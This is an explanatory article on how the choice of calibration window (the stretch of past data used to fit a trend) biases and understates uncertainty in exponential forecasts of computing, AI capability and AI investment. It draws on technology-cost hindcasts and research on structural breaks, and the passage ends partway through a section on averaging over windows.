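# How the length of past data biases forecasts of computing, AI capability and AI investment

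## What is a calibration window, and why does its length matter?

A calibration window is the stretch of past data that a forecaster uses to fit a trend. The term is common in electricity-price forecasting, where *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) defines it as the amount of past data used to estimate a model. AI forecasters usually fit a growth curve to some years of data and extend it to predict how much computing power developers will use to train AI models in 2030, how hard a task those models will complete, or how much money investors will put into them. The forecast can depend heavily on where they choose to start the data.

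### Growth rates and doubling times

Most of these forecasts assume exponential growth, which means growth by a constant percentage. Something that starts at 100 and grows by 40 percent a year is multiplied by 1.4 each year, so it goes to 140, then 196, then 274. The amount added gets bigger every year, so the curve on an ordinary graph gets steeper.

On a logarithmic scale, the same data form a straight line. Equal distances on this scale represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so multiplying by 1.4 each year adds about 0.336 to the natural logarithm each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the cost of a technology as p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt). Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln p(t) = ln p(0) + μt, a straight line with slope μ.

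Three ways of stating the growth rate follow from that slope:

- yearly factor = e^slope
- doubling time in years = ln 2 / slope, or about 0.693 / slope
- yearly factor from a doubling time of D months = 2^(12/D)

A slope of 0.336 therefore means a yearly factor of 1.4 and a doubling time of just over two years, while a doubling time of six months means fourfold growth a year. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply this method to AI data. They take logarithms, fit a straight line by ordinary least squares (the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points), and divide ln 2 by the slope. To get a forecast, one multiplies the latest value by the yearly factor once for every year ahead. The forecast horizon is the time between the last data point and the date being forecast.

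### One series, three windows

Suppose someone has recorded an invented quantity once a year for twelve years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 21 | 30 | 42 | 44 | 50 | 75 | 130 | 170 | 190 | 330 | 540 |

The quantity plainly grows, though unevenly. Some years add 5 percent and others more than 70. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the last three, six and twelve values, and carrying each slope five years forward from the final value of 540, gives this:

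| Calibration window | Slope | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Projection for year 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 years | 0.522 | 1.69 | 1.3 years | 7,350 |
| Last 6 years | 0.365 | 1.44 | 1.9 years | 3,350 |
| All 12 years | 0.296 | 1.34 | 2.3 years | 2,370 |

The highest projection is about three times the lowest, though all three use the same record and the same method. The gap also depends on the forecast horizon, because an error in the slope compounds. The highest and lowest projections differ by only 25 percent one year ahead, but would differ by a factor of nearly ten after ten years.

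Twelve uneven values are too few to show which of the three a forecaster should believe. A line through the first six years gives growth of 23 percent a year, and a line through the last six gives 44 percent, so something may have changed around year 6. A lasting change in the growth rate, or in the process that produces the data, is called a structural break. If one happened here, the twelve-year fit averages a process that has ended with one that is still running. If nothing changed and the later years were high by chance, the full record gives the steadiest estimate.

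### Trying the windows on the past

One thing a forecaster can do is run a backtest: go back to a past date, forecast with only the data available then, and compare the forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond, who mostly call this hindcasting, did it for 53 technologies. They prefer it to checking how well a curve fits because it tests prediction directly, and a curve can fit the past very well and predict badly. (They also derived a formula for the error that a short window adds.)

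Each row of this small backtest on the invented series is a forecast for year 12, when the actual value was 540.

| Forecast made at the end of | Using the last 3 years | Using all years so far |
|---|---|---|
| Year 7 | 284 | 222 |
| Year 8 | 879 | 354 |
| Year 9 | 580 | 379 |
| Year 10 | 278 | 324 |

The three-year forecasts show scatter, with two far too low, one far too high and one about right. The long-window forecasts are closer together, but all are too low because the slow early years hold the slope down. This is bias, or error that leans in one direction on average. If growth had slowed after year 6, the long-window forecasts would have tended to be too high. The average miss is about the same size in both columns, a factor of 1.6 for the short window and 1.7 for the long. Four forecasts of a single outcome are far too few to rank the two methods, and a serious backtest needs many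 series or many dates.

The forecast from year 8 also shows how a short window can lead people to underestimate uncertainty. The line through years 6, 7 and 8 passes within 5 percent of all three values. A careful forecaster would add a prediction interval, a range said to contain the future value with a stated probability. Because the fit is so close, an interval of 20 percent either side of the forecast might have seemed generous. It would have run from roughly 700 to 1,050, but the outcome was 540.

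One miss is little evidence of overconfidence, since a 95 percent interval should miss one time in twenty. Overconfidence means that, over many forecasts, intervals contain the outcome less often than their stated rate. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) explains that intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data would suggest. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that, for a common family of models based on exponential smoothing, intervals labelled 95 percent may contain only 71 to 87 percent of outcomes. The usual calculation allows for random noise in the series but omits other sources of error, including error in the estimated slope and the choice of the wrong model. With only three data points, the estimated slope is very uncertain.

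### Years and data points

"Short" and "long" here always refer to the number of years a window covers, regardless of how many data points it contains. Measuring more often within a short window often does not make up for its short length.

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, explained why for share prices. He assumed that the logarithm of the price follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant average step, the drift, plus a random shock that is never undone. The natural estimate of the drift is the total change in the logarithm divided by the time elapsed, so only the first and last values affect it. In the invented series, the estimated growth rate over years 10 to 12 depends only on 190 and 540, not on the 330 in between. Monthly readings would raise the number of points from three to twenty-five without changing the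 estimate. The variance of the estimated growth rate does not depend on the number of points either. It is σ²/h, where σ² is the variance of the shocks per year and h is the length of the window in years.

Measuring a series more often improves the estimate of how large its shocks are, but does little to improve the estimate of how fast it grows. Merton calculated that an estimate of the shocks' variance from yearly data has a standard error about nineteen times as large as one from daily data over the same period.

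The result depends on the shocks being permanent. If the noise is only measurement error, so that an error in one month's reading doesn't affect the next, extra data points average it out and make the estimated slope more accurate. Real series usually contain both permanent shocks and measurement error.

### The AI series and why they are short

Forecasters of AI extrapolate three main kinds of series. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Capability scores measure what models can do. One that forecasters often quote is the task horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 50 percent of the time (or 80 percent in a stricter version). Investment is the money that goes into AI companies and the infrastructure they run on. O'Neill and colleagues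 fitted trends to examples of all three. The yearly factors below are converted from their doubling times.

| Series | Period | Points | Doubling time in months (95% confidence interval) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 2010–2024 | 47 | 5.3 (5.1–5.5) | 4.8 |
| Task horizon, 80% success | 2019–2025 | 32 | 6.8 (6.0–7.8) | 3.4 |
| Private investment in generative AI | 2019–2024 | 6 | 11.3 (7.9–20.1) | 2.1 |
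| Private investment in all AI | 2013–2024 | 12 | 27.1 (23.0–32.9) | 1.4 |

The intervals around these figures describe how well each line's slope fits the data inside its window, assuming that a simple exponential is the right model. They are not prediction intervals, and they do not account for a change in growth after the last point. O'Neill and colleagues started from 298 variables, kept the 158 whose fits passed tests of closeness and precision, and chose twelve of those to present. This selection made series with uneven growth less likely to be included.

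Training compute has the longest record of the three. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI, dates from about 2010, and forecasters commonly choose to start there, although older data exist. O'Neill and colleagues analysed the records of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, both in full and from 2010 onward. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling about every four and a half to six months. They took this figure from other sources, and language models drafted most of the review under human direction, but the figure agrees with the fit in the table.

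Capability records are shorter. The task-horizon series begins in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. On ordinary tests, models also run out of room to improve. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam for language models, rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to more than 86 percent in 2024, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts. A forecaster who wants a longer series has to combine several tests. The 32 points in the task-horizon series help average out differences between individual models. They help less with lasting changes, such as a new training method that every later model inherits, and the review mentions signs that the most recent growth has been faster than the whole series' seven-month doubling time implies.

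Investment data cover few years and, because the totals are annual, contain few points. O'Neill and colleagues use figures from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, which for investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) start only in 2019. The same source's figures for investment in AI as a whole go back to 2013 and double less than half as fast. The two series cover different kinds of investment as well as different periods, so the window alone cannot explain the difference in growth.

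### Short and noisy, or long and out of date

Economists who estimate average share returns have faced this problem for decades. *Maximum likelihood estimation of the equity premium* (Avdis and Wachter, 2013) explains that a forecaster who relies on a simple average can get a more precise estimate only by using older data, which may be less relevant to the present. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) describes the same trade-off for shorter windows, which adapt faster but contain less data.

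In theory, an intermediate window length is best. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) derives such a length for the data used to set prediction intervals when the process changes gradually. The bound on the error has one part that shrinks as the window grows and another that grows as older data are included. When the change is reasonably smooth, the best window length grows with the two-thirds power of the length of the whole record, so if the record is eight times as long, the best window is about four times as long. The result doesn't give a number of years, which depends on how noisy the series is and how fast it is changing. A forecaster seldom knows either, and a sudden break would violate the assumption of gradual change.

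Electricity forecasters have years of daily prices to test on, but they have not found a rule for choosing the window length that works everywhere. *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022) tested different lengths in four electricity markets over 916 days and found that the choice could change accuracy a great deal. Forecasts got worse as the window got longer in some markets and followed a different pattern in others, and the best length could be identified only afterwards. Forecasters often combine several windows instead of choosing one. The benchmark model in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* uses windows of 8 weeks, 12 weeks, 3 years and 4 years together, because mixing short and long windows had given better forecasts in earlier tests.

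## How much forecast error does a short window add?

If the underlying growth rate never changes, the error has an exact formula, which Farmer and Lafond write in terms of K, the size of the random shock in a typical year; τ, the forecast horizon in years; and m, the number of yearly changes in the calibration window. Six years of data contain five yearly changes, so a six-year window has m = 5.

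### Deriving the formula

Let y(t) be the logarithm of the quantity in year t. In a random walk with drift,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the true drift and n(t) is that year's shock. The shocks are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. With K = 0.3, a shock of one standard deviation leaves the quantity about 35 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the gain is permanent.

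The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes. Call the estimate μ̂. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus μ̂τ. The actual outcome is the latest value plus μτ plus all the shocks of the next τ years. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of the next τ shocks)

Each future shock has variance K², and variances of independent shocks add, so together they contribute τK². More past data cannot reduce this part.

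The rest is estimation error. The average of m independent changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster applies the same wrong growth rate in every future year, so the mistake grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². That contributes τ²K²/m. Past shocks tell us nothing about future ones, so the two parts add:

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond credit the basic result to Sampson (1991). It also appears in an online forecasting textbook, where *3.5 Prediction intervals* gives the standard deviation of a drift forecast as σ√(h(1 + h/T)), where h is the horizon and T is the length of the series. According to R-bloggers, a random walk with drift is one of the few special cases where a formula can account for uncertainty in the estimated parameters as well as random noise.

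Estimation error contributes τ/m times as much to the expected squared error as future shocks do, so its share depends on the length of the forecast horizon, τ, relative to the window, m. When the horizon equals the window, estimation error and future shocks each contribute half. In a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, estimation error contributes two thirds.

### A ten-year forecast

A K of 0.3 is realistic for computing hardware. Farmer and Lafond estimated 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips, against 0.1 or less for most of the industrial chemicals in their data. With K = 0.3, τ = 10 and m = 5, the expected squared error is 0.09 × 30 = 2.7. Its square root is 1.64, and e^1.64 is about 5.2. So the outcome will typically differ from the forecast by a factor of about 5.2 in either direction, and about a third of outcomes will differ by more.

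The table repeats the calculation for longer windows. The last two columns show how often a nominal 95 percent prediction interval contains the outcome if the forecaster allows for future shocks but treats the estimated growth rate as exact.

| Yearly changes in window (m) | Typical error after ten years | Coverage if K is known | Coverage if K is also estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 5.2 | 74% | 68% |
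| 10 | factor of 3.8 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | factor of 3.2 | 89% | 87% |
| Unlimited | factor of 2.6 | 95% | 95% |

The 74 percent figure applies to a forecaster who counts only future shocks. The forecaster's 95 percent interval extends 1.96 × 0.3 × √10 = 1.86 either side of the forecast in logarithms, a factor of 6.4 up or down. But the true standard deviation of the error is 1.64, so the interval extends only 1.13 standard deviations each way, and a normal distribution has 74 percent of its probability in that range. An interval that covered 95 percent would have to extend by a factor of 25 in each direction. An interval that wide is hardly any use for planning, but five yearly changes with this much noise don't justify a narrower one.

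In practice the forecaster has to estimate K too, from the same few changes. Sometimes the shocks in the window happen to resemble one another, so the estimate K̂ comes out too small and so does the interval, as in the three-year forecast from year 8 of the invented series. Farmer and Lafond therefore measure each error in units of K̂, and the formula becomes

expected value of (error/K̂)² = (m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

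The extra factor arises because a normally distributed error divided by an estimated standard deviation follows Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. Here the distribution has m − 1 degrees of freedom, so its variance is (m−1)/(m−3), which is 1.12 for m = 20, 2 for m = 5 and infinite for m = 3.

This factor measures how badly a forecaster can misjudge the likely error. It doesn't make the central forecast worse, because that forecast doesn't use K̂. Estimating K from five changes raises the multiplier for a 95 percent interval from 1.96 to 2.78. A forecaster whose estimate of K was exactly 0.3 would have to allow for an error of nearly a factor of 100 in either direction.

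### Upward bias in the mean

The errors described so far are scatter around an unbiased median projection. In logarithms, the estimated growth rate is as likely to be too high as too low, so half of all projections land above the true median outcome and half below.

The mean projection is too high. With K = 0.3 and m = 5, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.3/√5, or 0.134 a year. A forecaster who is one standard error too high will overshoot after ten years by a factor of e^1.34, or 3.8. One who is equally far too low will reach 0.26 times the right value. Their average is about 2.0 times the right value, because compounding makes the high mistake much larger in absolute terms. Averaging over all possible mistakes gives an upward bias of

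exp(τ²K²/2m)

which is about 2.5 for m = 5 and 1.25 for m = 20.

These figures compare the average projection with the median outcome. Future shocks also compound, which makes the average outcome higher than the median by a factor of exp(τK²/2), or 1.57 here. Compared with the average outcome, the average five-change projection is still 1.57 times too high, and the average twenty-change projection is about 20 percent too low. The average projection matches the average outcome when the forecast horizon equals the window.

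A single projection needs no correction if it is treated as the middle of the range. The bias appears when people average projections or add them up, for example to forecast total spending across many companies. A few series with lucky recent growth then dominate the total. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost of a technology for a related reason. The expected cost also depends on the variance, and uncertainty about the parameters makes the expected cost grow without limit as the horizon lengthens.

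### Choosing the start date after seeing the data

The formulas assume that the forecaster chose the window without looking at the growth inside it. But forecasters often notice that growth has been remarkable since a certain year and start the trend there. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last values, so starting at an unusually low point raises it.

Suppose the true growth rate is constant, K is 0.3, and a forecaster estimates growth over the last five years and the last twenty, then keeps the higher estimate. The two estimates differ only by chance, and the standard deviation of their difference is 0.3 × √(1/5 − 1/20), or 0.116. The higher estimate exceeds the true growth rate by an average of 0.116/√(2π), or about 0.046 a year. After ten years, the typical projection is too high by a factor of 1.6. A forecaster who prefers slow growth and keeps the lower estimate will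 be too low by the same factor. Adding more start dates to choose from can only increase the average error.

Unlike the bias in the mean, this bias shifts the median, so reporting a median doesn't remove it. It is also larger for short windows, because chance affects their estimated growth rates more. If people only pay attention to a trend when its estimated growth is at least one standard error above the truth, they overestimate growth by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Compounded over ten years, that overestimate makes the forecast too high by a factor of 7.7 if the window has five yearly changes, and 2.8 if it has twenty.

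A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing a start date for reasons independent of the growth data. If engineers adopted a new production method in a known year, a forecaster could reasonably start there whatever growth did next, since a structural break would make the older data misleading. An apparent take-off in growth is a weaker reason, because a random walk with constant drift regularly produces stretches that look like one.

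### Why a regression line looks too certain

Many forecasters fit an ordinary regression line through all the points instead of averaging the yearly changes. The usual error formula for such a line assumes that the points' deviations from it are independent. In a random walk, however, a shock in one year shifts every later value, so the points stay on one side of the line for years at a time. The formula treats each point as new evidence about the slope, even though many reflect the same shock.

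The regression formula can greatly understate the standard error of the yearly growth rate. For 21 yearly values with K = 0.3, it typically reports a standard error of 0.013, but the true one is 0.072, more than five times as large. With six yearly values, the true standard error is 2.6 times the reported one. A longer window therefore makes the estimated growth rate more accurate but the reported precision more misleading, because the formula treats the data as stronger evidence than they are.

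When the line fitted to 21 values is extended ten years, the regression's error formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.6. The actual typical error is a factor of about 3.8, and a nominal 95 percent interval contains the outcome only about half the time. Some of that error arises because the regression forecast continues from the fitted line. The random-walk forecast avoids this by continuing from the latest value, which already includes every permanent shock to date.

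Farmer and Lafond found that the random-walk version gave more accurate forecasts of technology costs on average, especially at short horizons. They couldn't determine whether shocks were permanent in each individual series, because statistical tests for this work badly on such short records. The same uncertainty applies to AI data. O'Neill and colleagues used an ordinary regression to calculate their confidence interval for the doubling time of training compute, so the more shocks to training compute persist, the more the interval understates the uncertainty.

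### The backtest on 53 technologies

To test the formula on real data, Farmer and Lafond collected yearly cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. At every possible year in each record, they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast every later year. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than twenty years ahead. Dividing each error by K̂ let them pool slow, steady technologies with fast, erratic ones.

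Many of these forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure, ran the same forecasts on them, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. Independent shocks could not account for them. Farmer and Lafond then let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

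y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. This means that 63 percent of one year's surprise carries over into the next year's change, which gives a correlation of about 0.45 between successive yearly changes. One cause may be that many records give the average cost over a year, and averaging a random walk creates correlation even when the underlying shocks are uncorrelated.

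When θ is positive, good years tend to follow good years, so a short window is more likely to catch an unrepresentative run. Future shocks also add up to a larger error. In the ten-year example, θ = 0.63 raises the typical error from a factor of 5.2 to 8.5 for m = 5, and from 3.2 to 4.7 for m = 20. Even long records leave forecasts uncertain. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar modules, which had been falling by about 10 percent a year, and still found a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

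Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 for θ because it reproduced the size of the errors, so it is not a measured property of technology. When they estimated θ directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, and simulations with that value did not match the observed distribution of errors. The higher value probably also reflects other factors that make forecasts worse, such as changing growth rates. They say they could not establish whether the model is correctly specified.

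#### Did longer windows forecast better?

Farmer and Lafond repeated the test with windows of m = 4, 8, 12 and 16, and forecast errors fell with each increase, roughly as expected if growth rates are constant. The pattern held when they extended the test to m = 35, though only five technologies had long enough records for that window.

These errors are measured in units of K̂, so only part of the fall comes from better forecasts. In theory, the squared error in those units should fall by a factor of 5.6 between m = 4 and m = 16 for a ten-year forecast with independent shocks. Better forecasts account for a factor of only about 2.2. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from the (m−1)/(m−3) term, which shrinks because a longer window gives a better estimate of the noise. That better estimate is also worth having, but it doesn't bring the central forecast closer to the outcome.

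The forecasts also showed some sign of bias at long horizons, where progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish this bias from chance up to eleven years ahead. The evidence was stronger at longer horizons, but it came from fewer forecasts and fewer technologies.

#### What the sample leaves out

The 53 technologies were the ones with available data, and their records often have only 15 or 20 yearly values. A large share are chemicals, and the data for many of these come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so those records stop at about that date. Nearly all the data are costs or prices per unit, which don't account for changes in quality. Television sets, for example, became much better over the years their record covers.

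The test for significant improvement used each technology's full record, which no forecaster at the time could have seen. It removed thirteen technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A technology that improved for five years and then stalled permanently could also fail the test, which would exclude its bad forecasts from the results. The published errors are therefore probably smaller than the errors a forecaster would make if they had to pick promising technologies in advance.

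Long records also get a lot of weight, because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a record's length. American milk production, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found qualitatively the same results when they gave every technology equal weight and when they removed a random half of the technologies.

### Adding production data

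A forecaster with a short record could try to reduce the error by modelling why costs fall. The best-known such model is the experience curve, or Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested it on 51 of the 53 technologies, again with windows of five yearly changes.

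The experience curve forecasts used actual future production figures, a considerable advantage that a real forecaster would not have. Even so, they were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from the plain time trend. When one method missed badly, the other usually did too, and in the same direction.

This follows from the error formula, in which the estimation term for an experience curve depends on how much production growth varied in the past. If production surged in some years and stalled in others, the forecaster can estimate its relationship with cost more precisely. But cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out these changes, and in most of these records it grew at a nearly constant rate. When the rate is exactly constant, the formula again reduces to τ + τ²/m. Knowing cumulative production, the supposed cause of the cost changes, then adds almost nothing to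 the forecast because it rises steadily with time.

Lafond and colleagues had the same difficulty with correlated shocks as before. The degree of correlation that best matched their errors changed with the window and the maximum horizon. They took this as a sign that the model was wrong in some respect or that the process was changing. They also warn that their data probably have a strong sample bias, because the data come from published examples of experience curves.

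### When the average growth rate drifts

These formulas all assume that growth varies around a fixed average. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, studied how long-run economic forecasts are affected if that average can change over time. They call a forecast long-run if its horizon is long relative to the available data, so predicting 32 years of growth from 68 years of records counts as one.

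There isn't enough economic history to backtest many forecasts of that kind, so they used financial data and kept the same ratio of observation period to forecast period. They used 260 days of observations to forecast the average over the next 130 days, and repeated this through decades of records. The table shows how often nominal 90 percent intervals contained the outcome.

| Series | Intervals assuming a fixed average | Intervals allowing the average to wander |
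|---|---|---|
| Daily returns on the S&P 500 | 88% | 93% |
| Squared daily returns, a measure of volatility | 69% | 88% |
| Interest rate on three-month Treasury bills | 24% | 85% |

The intervals in the middle column already include estimation error. They work well for share returns, whose average is fairly stable, but fail badly for interest rates, which can stay high or low for years. If the growth rate of an AI series also stayed high or low for years, its prediction intervals would be far too narrow even with the τ²/m term added.

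Short samples contain little information about whether slow growth persists. Müller and Watson explain that, with sixty years of data, uncertainty about average growth over the next thirty years depends almost entirely on how the series behaves over cycles longer than ten years. Sixty years contain few such cycles, no matter how often the series is measured. The data on American economic growth per person fit both a slight tendency for slow periods to persist and a slight tendency for growth to catch up afterwards.

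The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, simulated 75-year growth with fixed parameters, as though it knew the long-run average exactly. This made its 80 percent interval too narrow, yet the interval was still close to Müller and Watson's, which ran from 1.3 to 2.5 percent a year. Müller and Watson attribute this to an offsetting error. The office's model also left out the possibility that growth catches up after a slump, which made the interval wider. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) applied other methods to the same kinds of data and got wider intervals than Müller and Watson's, especially for GDP.

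A long record can also make an interval far too wide. Müller and Watson imagined a forecaster in 1946 using data since 1901 to predict average growth per person over the next 46 years. The 67 percent interval ran from 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year, because the data included two world wars and the Depression. Growth then became much steadier, and averaged 2.1 percent. With the postwar level of noise, the interval would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent, less than a third as wide. Müller and Watson add that the wide interval was more reasonable in 1946 than it looks now, since many people then expected a return to the conditions of the 1930s.

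## When do older data make a forecast worse?

Older data make a forecast worse if growth has since changed so much that the resulting bias outweighs the precision gained from more data. In May 2023, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked Huw Pill, chief economist of the Bank of England, why the Bank looked at only the last 30 years of its more than 300-year history when judging the risks to inflation. Pill replied that policy had changed. The Bank has had an inflation target for about 30 years, and it followed different policies during earlier periods of high inflation.

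Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, describe this exchange and add that the 30 years up to 2019 were also unusual in having no large shocks like the pandemic or the war in Ukraine. In February 2022 the Bank forecast inflation of 5.5 percent for early 2023, but it reached 10.2 percent. Other central banks made similar mistakes, so the choice of data window may not have caused the error. But a forecaster who drops the data from an old policy regime also loses the record of the shocks that happened under it.

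### The case for a short window

Suppose a quantity has grown by 40 percent a year for a long time. Its growth then rises to about 130 percent a year and stays there, which is an increase of 0.5 in yearly log growth. Two years later, a forecaster estimates log growth by averaging the last 15 yearly changes. Thirteen of them predate the rise, so on average the estimate is too low by thirteen fifteenths of 0.5, or 0.43 a year. Over five years, that makes the forecast too low by a factor of about 9.

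A forecaster who uses only the two changes since the break has a noisy estimate, but an unbiased one. With K = 0.3, its standard error is 0.21 a year, which compounds to a typical error of a factor of 2.9 over five years, in either direction. (Both figures leave out future shocks, which affect the two forecasters equally.)

Collecting more old data would increase the first forecaster's bias and narrow the prediction interval around the wrong value. Waiting reduces this bias only slowly. After five more years at the new rate, a forecaster who keeps every observation still misses 65 percent of the rise. The noise in the series limits how large the error from a two-year window is likely to be, but the bias from old data grows with the size of the break and has no upper limit.

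*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) compares ways of forecasting extreme financial losses. Forecasts that used fixed windows or all past data reacted late to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Averaging over calmer periods dilutes new losses, so these forecasts can understate risk during a crisis. Li and colleagues also tested an adaptive method that picks, on each date, the longest window whose estimate fits every shorter, more recent window about as well as that window's own estimate does. This method reacted faster to both crises and scored better overall.

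### The break-even rule

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that discarding all data from before the latest break, which is the usual advice, often makes a forecast worse, even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened. Old data add bias but reduce scatter, and if the break is small, the reduction in scatter outweighs the added bias.

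To derive the exact break-even point for a random walk with drift, let m be the number of yearly changes in the full record, v the number since the break, and Δ the shift in yearly log growth. As before, K is the size of the random shock in a typical year.

A forecaster who uses only the data since the break has an unbiased estimate of growth, with expected squared error

K²/v

A forecaster who uses everything has less noise, K²/m, but misses a share (m−v)/m of the shift. The expected squared error is therefore

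Δ²(m−v)²/m² + K²/m

The full record wins when the second expression is smaller than the first. Rearranging gives

Δ² < K²m / (v(m−v))

The same rule follows from the error formula in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010). The forecast horizon τ doesn't appear in the rule because it multiplies both windows' squared errors by τ². If growth does not change again, the better window for a one-year forecast is also the better window for a ten-year forecast, though choosing the wrong one adds much more error to the ten-year forecast.

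With K = 0.3, m = 15 and v = 2, the right-hand side is 0.09 × 15/26 = 0.052, so the break-even shift is about 0.23 log units a year. Growth would have to jump from 40 percent a year to about 76 percent before including the thirteen older changes made the forecast worse. A suspected break in AI progress in 2024 would also have about two yearly changes after it.

The table gives the typical error in the estimated yearly log growth for shifts of different sizes. The last column is a simple average of the two estimates.

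| Shift in log growth | Growth changes from 40% to | Last 2 changes | All 15 changes | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.23 | 76% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 131% | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

A forecaster can also use only some of the old data. For one extra year (m = 3), the rule gives a threshold of 0.37, so including the last year before the break improves the estimate unless growth has jumped from 40 percent to more than 100 percent. At the break-even shift of 0.23, using a window of three or four changes gives an expected squared error about 20 percent lower than using all the old data or none. Taking the simple average of those two estimates lowers the error further, to 43 percent below that of either one.

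Pesaran and Timmermann list the conditions that favour keeping more old data: a small break, few observations since the break, and less noise before the break than after. If the older data are much noisier, they add less precision, so the case for dropping them is stronger.

### Why recent breaks are hard to measure

To apply the rule, a forecaster needs to know when growth changed and by how much. The right-hand side of the rule equals K²/v + K²/(m−v), which is the variance of the difference between estimated growth after the break and before it. So at break-even, the shift equals one standard error of its estimate, or 0.23 in the example. A standard significance test requires an estimated shift of about two standard errors, or 0.45. If the true shift is between 0.23 and 0.45, old data make the forecast worse, but the forecaster usually can't show that growth has changed. A true shift of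 0.34 would pass the test only about a third of the time, even if the forecaster knew K and the date of the break.

More years of data after the break reduce this uncertainty. But Pesaran and Pick point out that the information may matter less by then, because the forecaster has enough recent data to get a reasonable estimate without it.

In practice the date of the break is uncertain too. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations and estimated the date of the break with a standard statistical procedure. When a small break came after observation 25, the average estimate was 16. When a larger break came after observation 75, the average estimate was 62. Both estimates were too early on average, so the forecaster kept too much old data. Pesaran and Timmermann also estimated the size of the break and used it to calculate the best window. This generally did slightly worse than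 using only the data after the estimated break, because the estimates of the date and size were both poor.

Pesaran and Pick measured how much not knowing the date of a break adds to forecast error. Their simulated series also had 100 observations. The table shows the expected squared error of a forecast one step ahead, in multiples of the shocks' variance, when the break came ten observations before the end. Its values combine their error formula with the differences they report. A forecaster who knew the growth rate exactly would score 1.00.

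| Size of break, in standard deviations of the shocks | All data | Data since the break, date known | Data since the break, date estimated | Average over many windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

For the two smaller breaks, trying to detect the break was worse than ignoring it, because a forecaster who misplaces the break throws away good data. At 0.75 standard deviations, knowing the break's date would have helped a lot, but estimating it lost most of that benefit. Detection beat averaging only for the largest break. With K = 0.3, that break is a shift of 0.3 in yearly log growth, enough to raise growth from 40 percent to 89 percent a year. The procedure also had ten observations after the break.

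### Methods that avoid choosing one window

#### Averaging over windows

A forecaster can avoid having to estimate the break by fitting the same model to several windows and averaging the results. Recent data get more weight because they appear in every window, while old observations appear only in the long windows. In the average of the 2-change and 15-change estimates above, each of the last two changes gets 28 percent of the weight and each older change gets 3 percent.

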